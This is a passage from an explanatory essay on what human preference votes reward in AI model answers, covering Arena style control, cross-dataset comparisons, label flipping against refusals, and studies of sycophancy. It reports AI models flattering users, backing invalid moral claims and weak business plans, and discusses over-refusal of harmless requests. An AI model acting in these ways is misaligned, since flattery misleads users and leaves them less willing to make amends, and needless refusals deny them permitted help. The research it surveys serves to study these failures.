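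If style only distorted votes, removing its effect should bring the ranking closer to results on independent tests of what models can do. Zilinskas and colleagues checked this for 38 models with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The rank correlation was 0.717 for the raw ranking, 0.703 after adjusting for formatting, and 0.635 after all their adjustments. The drop from 0.717 to 0.703 was well within the margin of error, and adjusting for formatting brought no clear improvement on any of the other benchmarks they tried. This weakens the case for treating the adjusted ranking as the true one, but it isn't decisive, because the benchmarks don't measure everything users want and didn't cover some of the models that style control moved furthest. On Compar:IA's live ranking in July 2026, switching on style control moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first.

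*Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to clinical questions were systematically longer than the rejected ones, but tended to score lower on the qualities most important for safety. The extra text may still have explained more.

People also differ in how much they want to read. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), 32% of participants praised detail in their written comments and 12% praised brevity. Participants who more often asked for shorter answers in their other conversations gave length less weight in their ratings. The weight people give to length therefore partly reflects a real preference that varies between them, though requests in the same conversation as the rating showed no such link. Style control fits one coefficient for all voters, so it makes the same deduction whether a long answer went to someone who wanted detail or to someone who assumed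 that more text meant more effort.

### Keeping the content the same

An experiment could show whether formatting wins votes by itself. A researcher would make two versions of the critical reply to the business plan with the same words, one with headings and bold text and one without. Each voter would see one version, chosen at random, next to the same rival answer. Any difference in win rate beyond chance would come from the formatting.

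This would settle what causes the votes, but not whether the formatting helps readers. To test that, the researcher could also ask readers what was wrong with the plan, or time how long they took to find the problem. If readers of the formatted version noticed the missing cancellations more often, they would be voting for something useful. If they only felt better informed, a developer would have good reason to discount their votes.

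LMSYS said in 2024 that it wanted to run randomized trials on length and formatting. In September 2026, Zilinskas and colleagues were still calling for an experiment that changes presentation while keeping content fixed.

Length is harder to test in this way, because adding words without adding content makes an answer repetitive. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) come close in *JudgmentBench*. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal documents at three levels of quality and asked practicing attorneys to compare them in pairs. The better document was also the longer one in 99.3% of comparisons, so the attorneys may have preferred it for its length.

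To separate the two, Yang and colleagues kept the best documents and had the model write new, longer versions of the weaker ones, reversing the gap in length. If the best document had 1,500 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version had about 2,000. Twelve attorneys then repeated 300 of their earlier comparisons, and the win rate of the best documents fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

A simple calculation divides the original advantage into two parts. Suppose that quality adds $Q$ to the best document's win rate and length adds $L$, and that reversing the difference in length changes only the sign of $L$:

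$$0.703 = 0.5 + Q + L \qquad\qquad 0.437 = 0.5 + Q - L$$

Solving these equations gives 13.3 percentage points for length and 7.0 for everything else. On this reading, about two-thirds of the best documents' original advantage came from length, although the margin of error is roughly 44% to 94%. If all the documents had been the same length, the best ones would have won 57% of the time.

The attorneys were experienced professionals judging work in their own field, so expertise doesn't seem to protect people from being swayed by length. But Yang and colleagues don't claim to have isolated a bias. The model had to write new text to reach the target, and some of it may have been useful analysis that improved the weaker documents. In the original comparisons, the attorneys were about as likely to choose the better document when the gap in length was smallest (64.0%) as when it was largest (65.7%).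 They may have responded to which document was longer, but not much to the size of the gap.

Other researchers have tried to change a text's wording while keeping its meaning. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) asked people to compare scientific texts with versions rewritten by a language model. They tended to find the rewrites clearer and more exciting, but they preferred the original in a substantial number of cases and had no clear preference in many others. Readers can reasonably want clearer wording, so a preference for it is poor evidence of distortion.

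*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), which examines biases in models of people's preferences, offers a way to test one feature at a time. It uses one prompt to have a model make an answer vaguer by touching briefly on many aspects of the subject, and another to have it make the answer more specific at about the same length as the vague version. Voters could then choose between two similarly long replies to the entrepreneur, one that mentions a dozen business risks in passing and one that works through the cancellations.

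Until arenas run such tests, Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing the raw and adjusted rankings side by side, so that readers can see which models' positions depend on presentation. But a developer who trains on the votes has to decide how to treat style. Training on the raw votes rewards length and formatting, and correcting for them requires deciding how much of that reward to keep.

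## Do different unguided sources point to the same target?

Arena's voters favour long answers with headings and bold text, but a developer can't tell from their votes alone whether to copy that style. Knowing what people reward elsewhere would help. If unguided signals all approximated the same unstated target, visitors to a public arena, users of a discussion forum and participants in a paid survey should like roughly the same things in an answer.

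Agreement among the three sources wouldn't prove them right, because all three groups of people could overrate confident or tidy-looking text. Disagreement would mean either that some of the sources are poor guides to the target or that the target changes with the setting. For example, a joke might be welcome on a forum but out of place in a conversation about abortion.

### How to read a preference dataset

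Movva and colleagues had software propose qualities that might win votes, because researchers who picked qualities in advance, such as politeness, would miss any they hadn't thought of. They analyzed seven datasets and compared five in detail: Arena, PRISM, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF and a collection of Reddit comments. For Reddit, they counted a comment as preferred if it had at least ten upvotes and at least twice as many as the comment it was paired with.

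The method starts by converting each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning. For each pair of answers, the researchers subtract one embedding from the other. The result captures how the answers differ, but in numbers that nobody can interpret.

They then train a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This small neural network learns to rebuild each long list of numbers from a much shorter list of mostly zeros. The short list has 32 entries, called features, and on average four are nonzero for each pair. A feature is positive if answer A has more of some quality and negative if answer B has more. Because the network can use so few features at a time, each one tends to correspond to a difference that people can recognise.

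To name a feature, the researchers show GPT-5 five pairs in which the feature's value is large and ask what distinguishes the answers. A smaller model then applies the proposed description to 300 other pairs. If its judgments don't correlate with the feature's values, the researchers discard the feature. On the Arena data, they kept 22 of the 32 features.

Finally, they estimate how each feature relates to people's choices, with length held constant:

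$$\Pr(A \text{ chosen}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha + \beta z + \gamma \ell)}}$$

Here $z$ is the feature's value and $\ell$ is the difference in word count. The regression fits $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the choices. This resembles style control, but it adjusts only for length, so formatting can show up as one of the features. The researchers report each effect as the difference in predicted win rate between answers that have more of the feature than the competing answer and answers that have less. A 30-point gap could mean answers with more of the feature win 65% of the time and answers with less win 35%.

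These effects are correlations, so people may have chosen an answer for some other reason, but a reward model can learn the pattern either way. To check whether the features reflected people's reasons, the researchers compared them with 5,000 explanations that Community Alignment's participants wrote for their choices. About 60% of the explanations matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33% for four randomly chosen inactive features.

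The features achieved 93% of a trained reward model's improvement over chance in predicting choices on the Arena data, but only 30% on HH-RLHF. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as maths and coding problems, because embeddings are unlikely to capture whether an answer is correct. Their comparison therefore covers matters of taste and judgment, and people in different places may agree far more on the questions it excludes.

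Movva and colleagues distinguish measurable preferences (how paired answers differ) from expressed ones (which differences predict choices), but even an expressed preference is easy to misread. In Community Alignment, an emphasis on environmental sustainability lowered an answer's win rate by 34 points. In one pair, a user asked for elegant outfits for a formal event. The winning answer suggested a classic black tuxedo, while the losing one said that sustainability should come first and recommended renting or thrift shopping. Participants seem to have rejected advice that had little to do with the question. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because three-quarters of them placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. But a reward model trained on their choices could learn to penalize sustainability even where it is relevant.

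### Shared tastes and opposite ones

People in most of the datasets preferred direct answers that stayed on topic. In Community Alignment, concrete suggestions raised the win rate by 36 points over answers that turned to ethical or philosophical critique. In PRISM, an informative answer had a 44-point advantage over a refusal or a brief acknowledgment, and on Reddit, concise and direct advice added 31 points.

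People in both datasets also preferred structured responses. Headings, lists and bold text added 19 points on Arena, and responses written in prose instead of lists lost 48 points in Community Alignment. But preferences about lists varied more between Community Alignment participants than any other preference the researchers measured, and they estimate that 18% of participants preferred paragraphs.

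Movva and colleagues had trained a separate autoencoder on each dataset, so they needed a common set of features to compare the datasets on other qualities. They chose 12 fairly general features, took 10,000 pairs of answers from every dataset, and had GPT-5 mini judge which answer in a pair showed more of each feature.

Some effects ran in opposite directions in different datasets. Flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Arena's voters strongly favoured an informal, expressive tone, whereas in PRISM informality had the largest negative effect of all the qualities tested. Reddit users favoured answers that took a critical stance and stressed harms, but Community Alignment's participants disfavoured them.

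Refusing the user's request had the largest effect in the Arena data. It lowered an answer's win rate by 31 points, and this feature was active in 16% of pairs. Cautious, noncommittal phrasing lowered the win rate by 21 points, and avoiding sexual descriptions or roleplay lowered it by 14. The 14-point drop didn't change when the researchers removed every pair containing an explicit refusal, so voters were reacting to more than being refused.

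In HH-RLHF, by contrast, answers that went along with a violent or illegal request did 14 points worse. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, answers that fulfilled a harmful request did 34 points worse. The raters had different tasks, so these results don't directly contradict Arena's. For about a quarter of HH-RLHF's comparisons, Anthropic had asked its crowdworkers to mark the more harmful answer, while Arena asks which answer is better. PRISM is a fairer comparison because its participants also judged by their own standards. They disliked refusals too, but they were often reacting to a model that wouldn't discuss abortion or religion, which is a different complaint from being denied erotica.

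### The same traits in three datasets

*Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) made a similar comparison using 40 traits chosen in advance. It covered 10,000 Arena conversations from the summer of 2024, about 8,000 from PRISM, and 10,000 comparisons from MultiPref, for which two experts and two non-experts judged every pair. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash decided whether each trait applied to a pair and, if so, which answer showed more of it.

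They measure how much people's choices favour a trait by its strength. Their formula can be written as

$$\text{strength} = (2a - 1) \times r$$

where $r$ is the share of pairs in which the trait applies and $a$ is how often people chose the answer with more of it in those pairs. Refusal applied to 7% of the Arena pairs, and voters chose the refusing answer about one time in eight. Its strength was therefore (0.25 − 1) × 0.07, or about −0.05. A strong reaction to something rare and a mild reaction to something common can get the same score, so the table separates the two. The last three columns show $a$, worked out from the published agreement scores.

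| Answer with more of this trait | Arena pairs where it applies | Chosen on Arena | Chosen in PRISM | Chosen in MultiPref |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured formatting | 71% | 62% | 73% | 75% |
| Length | 96% | 58% | 64% | 68% |
| Confident statements | 43% | 62% | 61% | 65% |
| Politeness | 42% | 51% | 63% | 71% |
| Casual language | 12% | 60% | 35% | 60% |
| Refusal to answer | 7% | 13% | 34% | 59% |
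| Less harmful information | 6% | 34% | 69% | 67% |
| Offensiveness | 1% | 87% | 29% | 15% |

The three groups agreed on the traits in the first three rows, which are also among the most common. Findeis and colleagues conclude that the datasets mostly reward similar traits, with exceptions such as politeness and harm. But agreement on length, formatting and confidence is weak evidence of a shared target, because these traits can make a poor answer look good. The sharpest conflicts involve rare traits such as offensiveness, which applied to only 70 of the 10,000 Arena comparisons. A developer could reasonably care more about those 70 than about thousands of votes on bold text.

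People in all three datasets also tended to choose the answer that Gemini judged more factually correct, but Gemini is not a reliable judge of correctness. When two of the researchers labelled 101 Arena comparisons, Gemini agreed with them on which answer was more correct only 64% of the time, compared with 95% for length. Its judgments of tone can be unreliable too. In a separate comparison of models, Gemini gave GPT-5.1-Chat a strength of 0.03 for casual language, while Claude Haiku 4.5, judging the same answers, gave it 0.63. The row on casual language might differ with another judge, although Movva and colleagues, using GPT-5 mini, found the same contrast between Arena and PRISM.

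### Flipping the votes against refusals

Movva and colleagues also tried to remove Arena voters' dislike of refusals from the training data. They swapped the winner and the loser in the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, typically a refusal next to an answer with unsafe content. They then trained a small reward model on the altered votes and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models.

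Trained on the original votes, the reward model was right on 8.9% of the safety comparisons. Guessing would have scored 25%, so the model had learned to score unsafe answers higher. After the researchers flipped 1,000 labels, its accuracy rose to 46.2%. Its scores on the rest of the benchmark, which includes maths and following instructions, changed by no more than the margin of error. The flipped labels were a small share of the votes, which came from two Arena releases that together held about 240,000 conversations before filtering.

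The flips also changed the ranking of models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112 Elo points and overtook Gemini 1.5 Pro. A gain of that size turns an even match into one that the model wins about 66% of the time. Of 30 models, 16 moved by at least 50 points.

Whether flipping a vote corrects an error depends on why the person cast it. Someone who votes for praise of the business plan because they overlooked the missing cancellations has made a mistake, and might well change their vote if somebody pointed it out. Votes against refusals are different. One user asked for an interview with a plane-crash survivor who has evidently eaten the other passengers. Another conversation led to a story hinting at a sexual relationship between a woman and her dog. In each case one model wrote the text, the other declined, and the voter chose the first. These voters got what they had asked for, and more information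 about the answers would probably not have changed their minds.

Flipping a label therefore attributes to the voter a preference for the refusal that they didn't have. It replaces the voter's standard with the researchers', which makes the label prescriptive in Röttger and colleagues' sense. Movva and colleagues call the original votes misaligned, but votes can only be misaligned with some norm, and Arena never asked its voters to apply one.

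The norm may still be good. If somebody asks for help with a crime, other people have a stake in the answer, and the voter doesn't speak for them. That argument is much weaker for the interview with the cannibal, which has no obvious victim. The same feature covers both kinds of request, so the flips treat them alike. RewardBench 2's safety questions rest on a similar norm, so the higher score on that benchmark shows that the flips moved the reward model toward that norm efficiently, but it can't justify treating the two kinds of request alike.

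A developer could instead delete the disputed votes and write a separate rule for harmful requests. The remaining data would then have less influence on when the model refuses, and the rule would be open to criticism. Either method could also lead the model to favour refusals of harmless requests, so the developer would need to check for this.

### Different prompts, answers, questions or people

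The datasets may conflict because their contributors were talking about different subjects, not because they want different things from an assistant. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined 41,787 examples in which users made some kind of claim. In HH-RLHF the claims were mostly factual, while Community Alignment had relatively more about morality, relationships and how users saw themselves. PRISM's researchers steered many participants toward controversial subjects, where a flippant reply could easily offend. On Reddit, many people who upvote a comment didn't ask the question, and a joke can entertain them without helping the person who did.

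If subject matter explains the conflicts, a reward model could in principle learn to reward jokes in some conversations and penalise them in others. Movva and colleagues tested whether knowing the prompt helped predict choices within each dataset, using a score on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average score rose only from 0.717 to 0.726, even when they let the effect of an answer depend on the prompt. The gain was larger on HH-RLHF, from 0.647 to 0.674. These results give limited support to the idea that preferences depend on the subject, but the test was fairly crude, and prompts within one dataset differ less than prompts from two different datasets.

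The preferences a dataset reveals also depend on the answers people were offered. None of the 31 features that Movva and colleagues identified in Community Alignment concerns refusals. One model wrote all the answers there, and the shared prompts excluded several sensitive subjects, so participants had little chance to show what they thought of a refusal. Their data therefore can't confirm or contradict Arena's on refusals. Similarly, the dislike of sustainability probably wouldn't have appeared if the model hadn't raised the subject where nobody wanted it.

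The task researchers give people can change the result even when the subject is similar. *Beyond Preferences* (2026) compared how often certain themes appeared in written comments from HelpSteer 2, a preference dataset whose annotators explained particular choices, and from PRISM's opening survey, in which participants described how an AI system should behave in general. Tone came up in 3.6% of the HelpSteer comments and 25.5% of the PRISM ones, and safety came up in 2.5% of the HelpSteer comments and 10.7% of the PRISM ones. Directness was more common in HelpSteer, at 14.2% compared with 8.3%. The two groups of people also differed, so the task may not explain the whole gap.

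The best evidence on how much people's preferences differ comes from cases where they judged the same answers. In MultiPref, non-experts favoured longer answers somewhat more than experts did (a strength of 0.37 compared with about 0.31), and the two groups had similar preferences on the other main traits. These differences are small next to the reversals between datasets. But Movva and colleagues found that some preferences in Community Alignment varied significantly with participants' backgrounds. For example, the dislike of sustainability depended on their politics and country. Experts and non-experts in one study may be too alike to show how much people can differ.

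MultiPref took some of its prompts from Arena, yet its annotators chose refusals 59% of the time, compared with 13% for Arena's voters. That makes subject matter a less likely explanation for this conflict, though MultiPref also used prompts from other sources and had models write new answers. In a cleaner test, Arena's voters and a PRISM-style sample would see the same prompts and pairs of answers and be asked the same question about which is better, so any disagreement beyond chance would come from differences between the two groups.

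Developers who combine several datasets to train one model face these conflicts whatever their cause. Suppose a developer mixes equal numbers of Arena and PRISM comparisons in which one answer is more casual. Arena's voters chose the casual answer 60% of the time and PRISM's participants 35%. Unless the reward model can distinguish the two kinds of conversation from their text, it will learn the average, about 48%, and give casual and less casual answers nearly equal scores, even though each group had a preference.

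## Do people reward agreement when they should be corrected?

People can reasonably disagree about whether an assistant should joke or refuse, but a user can also be plainly wrong, as the meal-delivery entrepreneur is in thinking the forecast adds up. If people prefer answers that back them up even then, preference data collected without guidelines rewards sycophancy, and collecting more votes won't help. Their preference for agreement does much less harm if they mostly reward it when they are right.

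### The account from 2023

Researchers have usually blamed sycophancy on human feedback, and the standard reference is *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023). The paper first showed that five assistants of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, praised a poem or an argument more when the user claimed to like it or to have written it. The assistants also abandoned correct answers when the user asked whether they were sure. All five had learned from human feedback, so the researchers examined that feedback for a cause.

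"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" analyzed 15,000 pairs of answers from the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs. A regression, much like the one behind style control, then estimated how much each feature affected which answer people chose. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it hadn't seen, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

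Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer won. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of winning by more than about six percentage points, so an answer that agreed with the user and was otherwise equal would win at most about 56 votes in 100. Truthfulness also improved an answer's chances. The regression had no feature for whether the user's belief was correct, so part of the effect could have come from crowdworkers rewarding agreement with true beliefs.

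In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote three kinds of reply to a user who stated one: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive reply that agreed. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above the bare correction 95% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret because the agreeing replies were the best of 4,096 drafts, while the bare corrections gave no details. The agreeing reply usually lost to an explained correction, but it won 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

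Crowdworkers also tended to choose the explained correction, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access, and they weren't the people who held the misconceptions. The experiment therefore tested whether a well-written falsehood can fool an outsider, not whether people like hearing that they are right.

Sharma and colleagues concluded that human preferences were "likely" part of the cause of sycophancy, and other researchers have often repeated this without testing it further. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) followed three openly documented model families through training and found that most of the sycophancy was present before preference training. Preference training raised it in only four of nine comparisons. Even if training on preferences adds little, a developer who wants to use votes as evidence of the target behavior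 still needs to know what voters reward.

### Separating warranted agreement from sycophancy

In October 2026, researchers at Meta addressed this question with a measure that accounts for whether the user was right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* defines sycophancy as inappropriate agreement, which means endorsing a claim, preference or self-assessment when the context calls for correction, qualification or resistance. By this definition, praising the meal-delivery plan is sycophantic because its forecast leaves out cancellations, but giving the same praise to a sound plan would not be.

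Google's language model Gemini 3 Flash did the grading. It first picked out each claim the user made and gave it one of seven labels: valid, partially valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, religious or value-based, or unverifiable. It also judged how open the user seemed to criticism and how much harm a mistaken answer could do. Then it sorted the answers into seven types and scored them for agreeability, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit validation, with clarifying questions and neutral replies in the middle. Separately, it flagged answers that failed to challenge a claim that needed challenging.

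In one worked example, a landlord ignored black mold for six months while the user's daughter developed breathing problems. The user plans to open several accounts and ruin the landlord's ratings. An assistant can sympathize and encourage an honest review without being sycophantic, but if it also goes along with the fake accounts, its response is flagged as sycophantic.

Three of the researchers labelled 299 answers by hand and discussed the ones they disagreed on. The grader matched their majority verdict on 275 of the 299, or 92%. In the other 24 cases, it flagged an answer the researchers had let pass, so it is somewhat too strict. It also matched expert labels on 92 of 99 further examples it hadn't seen.

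### Small margins overall

The researchers sampled up to 50,000 comparisons each from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. This left 41,783 graded cases. Each four-way choice in Community Alignment became up to three pairs, each comparing the chosen answer with one of the others.

The main measure, the margin, is the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable answer minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The last column below leaves out pairs in which the two answers were equally agreeable and gives the share of the remaining pairs in which people chose the more agreeable answer.

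| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Margin | More agreeable answer chosen, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

The researchers say these results weaken the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because people generally prefer agreement. Ties are the most common outcome in all three datasets. The margins are modest, and many of the larger ones come from cases where the user was right. Community Alignment has almost no margin, partly because one model wrote all four answers and they seldom differed in how much they agreed with the user.

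Margins in agreeability also mix warranted and unwarranted agreement. The flags are a more direct test because they mark only answers that wrongly agree with the user. The researchers used a second flag for the opposite fault, challenging a user who was right. The next table covers pairs in which only one answer had a given fault and shows how often people chose that answer, calculated from the published shares.

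| Fault in one of the two answers | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed when it shouldn't have | 58% | 55% | 50% |
| Challenged the user when it shouldn't have | 41% | 26% | 39% |

Arena's voters disliked unwarranted criticism, choosing it only about a quarter of the time, but they didn't penalize unwarranted agreement. Even Community Alignment's participants were indifferent to sycophancy on this measure. The preference for wrong agreement is weak, as the researchers say, but votes will steer a model toward candour only if people choose the sycophantic answer much less than half the time. The grader's strictness may partly explain this result, since people would have found some of the answers it flagged acceptable.

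### Where the Arena stands out

The overall margins hide large differences between kinds of claim. The table gives the margins for five combinations of label and subject.

| The user's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
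| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |

When users were wrong on a moral or interpersonal matter, Arena's voters had the strongest preference for agreement in the table, while Community Alignment's participants slightly preferred disagreement. If ties were as common in these pairs as in the Arena overall, the voters chose the more agreeable answer about three times in four when the answers differed. The Arena margin also grew from 7.8 points when a mistaken answer could do little harm to 16.3 when it could do a lot, while the HH-RLHF margin fell from 12.5 to 2.9.

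Chance is unlikely to explain the Arena figure. The study reports only groups of more than 100 pairs, and with 100 pairs the margin of error would be about 13 points either way. Community Alignment's −2.3 is too close to zero to show that its participants preferred correction.

But some of the 23.4 points may come from voters who disliked being lectured, rather than from voters who wanted someone to take their side. The grader has no separate category for refusals, so a model that declined a request and explained why the request was wrong would probably count as challenging the user. Movva and colleagues found that Arena's voters strongly dislike refusals. The labels are also coarse, because each conversation takes the label of its worst claim. Arena users made an average of 2.5 claims per conversation, so the invalid claim may not always be the moral one.

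Arena voters didn't reward agreement with every mistake. When a user made an invalid claim but seemed open to criticism, the less agreeable answer did slightly better (a margin of −3.5). Users who sounded defensive or wanted validation favoured agreement more, and the Arena had a larger share of them than either of the other datasets. Someone who asks what is wrong with their business plan may well vote for the answer that tells them. Votes are least useful as a signal for people who haven't asked, who probably need correction most.

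### How far to trust the comparison

The hand-labelled checks tested the flags, not the finer agreeability score that the margins depend on. Models grade agreeability quite differently. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro regraded the Arena and HH-RLHF pairs, any two of the three graders agreed on which answer was more agreeable, or that neither was, only 54% to 61% of the time.

All three graders found a positive overall margin in every dataset. Depending on the grader, the margin was 8.6 to 10.2 points for the Arena and 1.5 to 3.4 points for Community Alignment. Random grading errors would tend to shrink a margin rather than create one. This check did not cover the breakdown by type of claim.

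A shared bias would be more serious, especially on moral questions. The study uses separate labels for contested claims and for claims that rest on faith or values, so the grader doesn't have to classify them as true or false. But Gemini still classifies some moral claims as invalid, and a voter who disagreed with that classification would appear to reward flattery.

Meta also has a stake in the result. All of the study's authors worked there, and three had helped create Community Alignment, the dataset that comes out best. The study's first recommendation is to collect preferences from representative groups and sample for diversity, much as Community Alignment does. But the authors have published their code, and they report findings unfavorable to Community Alignment. Among its American participants, for example, the margin was +10.1 when the user was wrong about a fact. That figure is rough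 because it comes from 375 pairs, or about 125 choices, but it suggests that careful recruitment doesn't remove the preference for agreement everywhere.

### What flattering advice does to people

The Arena's margin on moral and interpersonal claims matters more if bad agreement on such claims has consequences. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested this on people in conflict with someone else. They began with 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged every one of these posters to be in the wrong. Across 11 models, an average of 51% of answers were that the poster was not at fault.

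The first experiment on people used four such disputes in which GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Each of the 804 participants imagined being the poster in one dispute and read one reply. Half the replies were GPT-4o's own, and the other half used the forum's arguments in GPT-4o's style to say the poster was wrong. The researchers also varied whether the reply sounded like a close friend or a machine. Participants then rated the reply and their own behaviour on scales from 1 to 7.

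In the second experiment, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot was GPT-4o with a hidden instruction, chosen at random, to treat the user's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified.

| Participants who got the affirming replies, compared with the others | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
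|---|---|---|
| Thought they were in the right | 62% higher | 25% higher |
| Were willing to apologize or make amends | 28% lower | 10% lower |
| Rated the quality of the replies | 9% higher | 9% higher |
| Trusted the model's competence | 6% higher | 8% higher |
| Would use the model again for similar questions | 13% higher | 13% higher |

People gave better ratings to replies that left them surer of themselves and less willing to repair the relationship. The effects hardly changed when the researchers accounted for age, personality and attitudes to AI. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published a version under the same title in *Science*, with three experiments and a total of 2,405 participants.

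The second experiment has no neutral condition. It compares a chatbot that always sided with the user to one that always sided against them, so the gap between them could come from the harm of flattery, the benefit of criticism, or both. The researchers had also asked for ambiguous conflicts that no forum had judged. Some participants had presumably behaved well, and a chatbot that condemned them would have deserved a low rating. The first experiment avoids this problem because outsiders had agreed that the poster was wrong, and its gap in rated quality was also 9%.

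A 9% gap is only about half a point on the scale, which fits the modest margins in the preference datasets. Each participant saw only one kind of reply, so the ratings are more like thumbs in a product than arena votes. An arena voter sees two answers and could notice from a critical one what a flattering one left out. These experiments didn't test whether that comparison would change participants' ratings.

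### Kind words and false premises

Agreeable answers differ from critical ones in wording as well as substance, and people may be rewarding the wording. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a second paper by much the same group, helps to separate the two. It uses the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the image of themselves that people want to keep up in front of others. The paper calls a model that protects the user's face too much socially sycophantic, and it measures five ways of doing so. Two mainly concern wording: emotional reassurance, and hedged language that avoids telling the user what to do. The other three concern substance: saying the user is morally right, suggesting only ways to cope instead of changing the situation, and accepting a doubtful premise.

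The researchers used four of these measures, all but the moral verdict, to compare preferred and rejected answers to 1,404 requests for personal advice. The requests came from PRISM (946), LMSYS (359) and a dataset called UltraFeedback (99). The preferred answers contained more emotional reassurance and more hedged language, but they were no more likely to accept the user's premise or to suggest only ways of coping.

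In these requests, people seem to have rewarded gentleness more than a failure to challenge them. A developer could satisfy them by giving the same criticism more kindly. However, GPT-4o did the grading and matched the majority of three human annotators at least 83% of the time on each measure, so it could have missed a small difference in substance. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a later version of the paper covered four datasets and found significantly more social sycophancy in the preferred answers, but the differences were again small.

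Users may also fail to recognize flattery. In the experiments on interpersonal conflict, participants called the affirming and critical chatbots "objective" or "fair" about equally often. If they thought they were getting an impartial opinion, their high ratings for the affirming chatbot don't show that they wanted to be flattered.

Other users do notice when ChatGPT flatters them. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) read discussions from a large ChatGPT forum on Reddit, drawn from 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments. Many users found the compliments irritating. One, who relied on ChatGPT for a startup, deliberately proposed weak business ideas to test it and reported that it backed them all. But people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation often sought out affirming replies and said they helped.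 People who post about flattery have already spotted it, so we can't tell from the forum how common either attitude is among users in general.

Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, object that researchers rarely measure how people perceive the answers they call sycophantic, and none of the studies they reviewed did. They suggest a narrower term, such as "agreeableness bias", for results that come only from automated grading. That term would suit the margins for the Arena and Community Alignment, which record how far an answer agreed and whether somebody chose it, but not whether that person felt flattered, reassured or correctly informed.

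### Whose claim it was

The Meta researchers think the three datasets may differ because their participants had different tasks. Arena voters pick whichever answer they like. Community Alignment participants, in a study designed around values, may judge with values more in mind. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers chose the more helpful answer while playing the part of a user. None of the three groups had a rule about agreement, but they may have inferred one from the setting.

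Corrections were also more personal for some participants than for others. An Arena voter who defends their own conduct and gets corrected is judging a criticism of themselves. Crowdworkers in a simulated conversation may have made up the conduct they were defending. In Community Alignment, many people judged answers to prompts that somebody else had written, so a correction wasn't a criticism of them. They also had to justify many of their choices to auditors, which may have discouraged them from choosing flattery.

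The margins fit this explanation fairly well. HH-RLHF and the Arena have similar margins when users were right about a fact (+14.5 and +14.2, respectively), so their contributors seem to like warranted agreement about equally. The margins differ much more when a user was wrong on a moral or interpersonal matter (+3.4 and +23.4), where a real user would have most to defend. PRISM offers some further support, since its participants were also paid but wrote their own prompts, and they supplied two-thirds of the advice requests in which people preferred emotional reassurance.

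Three datasets can't show whether the cause is people's stake in their own claims or the protocol, because the datasets also differ in their models, subjects and dates. An experimenter could separate these explanations by showing the same two answers to the person who made the claim and to a stranger, and by asking half of each group which answer they liked and the other half which one a good adviser would give. If the people who made the claims favoured agreement under both questions, the cause would be their stake. If the question changed everyone's choices, the cause would be the protocol.

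The two causes would call for different remedies. If the question people are asked matters most, a product could change the one it shows beside the thumbs. If people's own stake matters most, developers face a trade-off, because the person who best knows what an answer is for is also the least able to judge criticism of themselves.

The researchers also recommend sorting existing data by whether the user was right, and reweighting it before training so that it doesn't reward agreement where correction is needed. For factual claims, a developer could use evidence to check whether the user was right. For the moral and interpersonal claims on which Arena's voters most favoured agreement, somebody must first decide that the user was wrong. Reweighting these votes, like flipping the votes against refusals, would replace the voters' standard with somebody else's.

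## What happened when models were trained on approval

When one of two Arena answers agrees with the user more than the other, voters choose it about 59% of the time. Training can exaggerate this mild preference, by an amount that depends partly on a setting the developer chooses.

### How a small preference grows

Developers usually want a tuned model to earn high rewards without drifting too far from the model they started with. For a given prompt, the standard objective is to find the answer probabilities $\pi(y)$ that maximize

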